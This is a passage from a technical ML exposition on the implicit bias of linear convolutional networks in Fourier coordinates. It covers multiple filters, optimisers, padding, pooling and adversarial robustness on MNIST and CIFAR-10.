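R(w) = 2√d · √(minimum over α of Σₖ |(Fw)[k]|² / (1 + α cos(2πk/d))), with α between −1 and 1.

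The penalty is smaller for low frequencies when α is positive and for high frequencies when α is negative. For a single training image whose neighbouring pixels are similar, as in a photograph, the best α is positive, so the small filter should favour low frequencies. With many images, however, the differences between classes may have a different spectrum. The measured networks had also probably not converged.

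Practical networks have many filters per layer, which the original theorem does not allow. For inputs with one channel, such as greyscale images, Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that R does not depend on the number of filters. The main step of the proof is to replace two filters with one. For any two filters of width K, there is a third of the same width whose squared Fourier magnitudes are the sums of theirs, so it can replace both without increasing the weight norm.

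Colour images are different because the network needs enough filters to treat the colours independently. With enough full-width filters, R is the sum over all frequencies of the ℓ2 length of the colour channels' coefficients. Its dual limits this length at each frequency, while the Fourier-ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 limits each colour separately. The two norms can therefore differ by a factor of up to √3, which is too small to matter much.

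Jagadeesan and colleagues also trained two-layer ReLU networks with biases to separate the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST. The total squared weights were about 10.6 for one-pixel filters, 4.9 for 3 by 3 filters and 3.9 for 8 by 8 filters. Increasing the number of filters from 1 to 8 changed these totals by less than 1 per cent. The linear theory's prediction that the total does not depend on the number of filters therefore seems to hold with ReLUs on an easy task, although the total does not measure how sparse or robust the networks were.

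### Optimisers, step sizes and starting weights

In Fourier coordinates, a linear convolutional network with full-width filters is a diagonal network, so its frequencies stay separate. Gradient descent preserves this separation because its path is the same under any change of coordinates that preserves length. Sign gradient descent and Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, lack this property. They adjust the individual pixels of a filter, which changes many frequencies at once. The theorem therefore does not apply to networks trained with them, even if every other assumption holds.

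The original theorem also assumes gradient descent on the whole training set, whereas practical training uses small random batches. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, analysed both methods for any number of layers. Their networks solve regression problems with a squared loss, so the weights stop at finite values instead of growing without limit. The networks also use real numbers instead of complex Fourier coefficients, so the results are only an analogy for image classifiers.

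Among all the coefficient vectors β that fit the data exactly, they found that training from small starting weights comes close to minimising a weighted ℓ1 norm,

Σₖ |β[k]| / b[k]^(1 − 2/L),

where b[k] is approximately the starting value of coefficient k. With two layers, the exponent is zero and every coefficient counts equally. With three layers, a coefficient that starts eight times as large as another counts half as much. Depth thus makes the starting weights more important here too, although the result is an ℓ1 norm at every depth and not the exponent 2/L of the classification theorem.

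How small the starting weights must be depends strongly on depth. Suppose a network has 1,024 non-negative coefficients with equal starting values, and the smallest ℓ1 norm that fits the data is 1. For very small steps, the bound that Bartolomaeus and Rauhut use guarantees a norm within 10 per cent of this minimum if each layer's weights start at about 0.007 in a three-layer network. The same guarantee requires starting weights of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ in a two-layer network. The bound may be pessimistic, but it suggests that a two-layer network trained from ordinary starting weights will not come near the ℓ1 solution in regression. A classifier can get closer by training longer, although this was slow in the control experiment.

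Finite steps have a milder effect. They act like a change in the starting weights, and Bartolomaeus and Rauhut proved that the resulting error shrinks at least in proportion to the largest step size. In their simulations, the difference was small even for medium steps. The same description holds for random batches if some β fits all the data. Step size and batches are therefore unlikely to explain a large failure of the sparsity prediction, at least for networks close to this model. The proofs do not cover momentum or steps above their stated limits.

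### Padding, pooling and several classes

The theory assumes that filters wrap around from one edge of an image to the opposite edge. Practical networks usually pad the edges with zeros instead, which mixes frequencies slightly near the edges. Gunasekar and colleagues expected similar behaviour with zero padding, and Jagadeesan and colleagues found that the number of filters still had little effect in linear networks that used it. When filters are small, padding affects only a small part of the image, so it is a minor concern.

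Pooling is a more serious departure from the theorem, which assumes a final layer with a separate weight for every position. Many image classifiers, including the WideResNets, average each channel over all positions before the final layer. Without nonlinear steps, such a network could respond to little except average brightness and colour, like the pooled MNIST network described earlier. A pooled classifier therefore depends on its nonlinear steps to recognise almost any shape. *Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks* avoids the same problem for rotations and reflections by leaving the final layer unconstrained.

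Having several classes changes the bias even in fully connected linear networks, where depth makes no difference when there is a single output. Gunasekar and colleagues explain that, with several outputs, a two-layer network favours weight matrices with a small nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), while training the matrix directly favours a small Euclidean norm. They expected the preference to become stronger with more layers. Robustness, however, depends on the differences between the classes' weight vectors, and a small norm for the whole matrix does not make every such difference as small as possible.

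### Adversarial training and new images

Corollary 2 guarantees robustness for the training images, but this guarantee hardly extends to other images. If a training image has radius r, a new image at Fourier-ℓ∞ distance t < r from it has a radius of at least r − t. But two 32 by 32 channels whose average brightness differs by only 1 per cent of the full range are 0.32 apart at frequency 0, which is about ten times the budget of 8/255. In practice, no test image is close enough to a training image for this bound to be useful.

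Robustness on new images depends on how well the implicit bias suits the data. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) compares upper bounds on the test error of linear classifiers under spatial ℓ∞ attacks. The bounds favour weights with a small ℓ1 norm when the correct labels depend on few coordinates. When the labels depend on many coordinates but each input has few large ones, the bounds favour a small ℓ2 norm, even though ℓ1 is the dual of the attack norm.

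The same trade-off could arise in Fourier coordinates, where photographs have few large coefficients. If the photographs' labels depend on details at many frequencies, a bias towards a small Fourier ℓ1 norm might not give the most robust predictions on test images, even for a linear network that satisfies every assumption of Corollary 2.

Adversarial training does not remove the implicit bias either. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers and very small steps, it leads to the weights that

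minimise ‖w‖ + λ‖w‖\*, subject to yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 for every i.

The first norm depends on the optimiser (ℓ2 for gradient descent), and the second is the dual of the attack norm. The factor λ grows with the training budget. At the largest budget that a linear classifier can withstand on the training data, every optimiser in the analysis reaches the same robust margin.

By analogy, a two-layer linear convolutional network trained against spatial ℓ∞ attacks should balance the Fourier ℓ1 norm against the spatial ℓ1 norm. This cannot produce a larger Fourier-ℓ∞ radius than standard training does, so the large gains in that radius from spatial adversarial training on CIFAR-10 must come from something the linear theory leaves out.

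In experiments on artificial data, Tsilivis and colleagues measured the gap between robust accuracy on training and test examples. When the inputs and labelling rules had many nonzero coordinates, gradient descent and coordinate descent had similar gaps after standard training. After adversarial training on few examples, the gap was more than 20 percentage points smaller for coordinate descent, whose ℓ1 bias matches the spatial ℓ∞ attack. Gradient descent on a diagonal network, which has a similar ℓ1 bias, also did better than gradient descent on an ordinary linear model.

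The linear results for gradient descent and sign gradient descent would not have predicted which optimiser makes nonlinear networks more robust. Tsilivis and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks to separate the digits 2 and 7 in MNIST, with perturbations of up to 0.2 per pixel. Both optimisers reached 100 per cent robust accuracy on the training images, but sign gradient descent was about 4 points better on test images. In convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, gradient descent did better, and its advantage grew with larger perturbation budgets and fewer training images.
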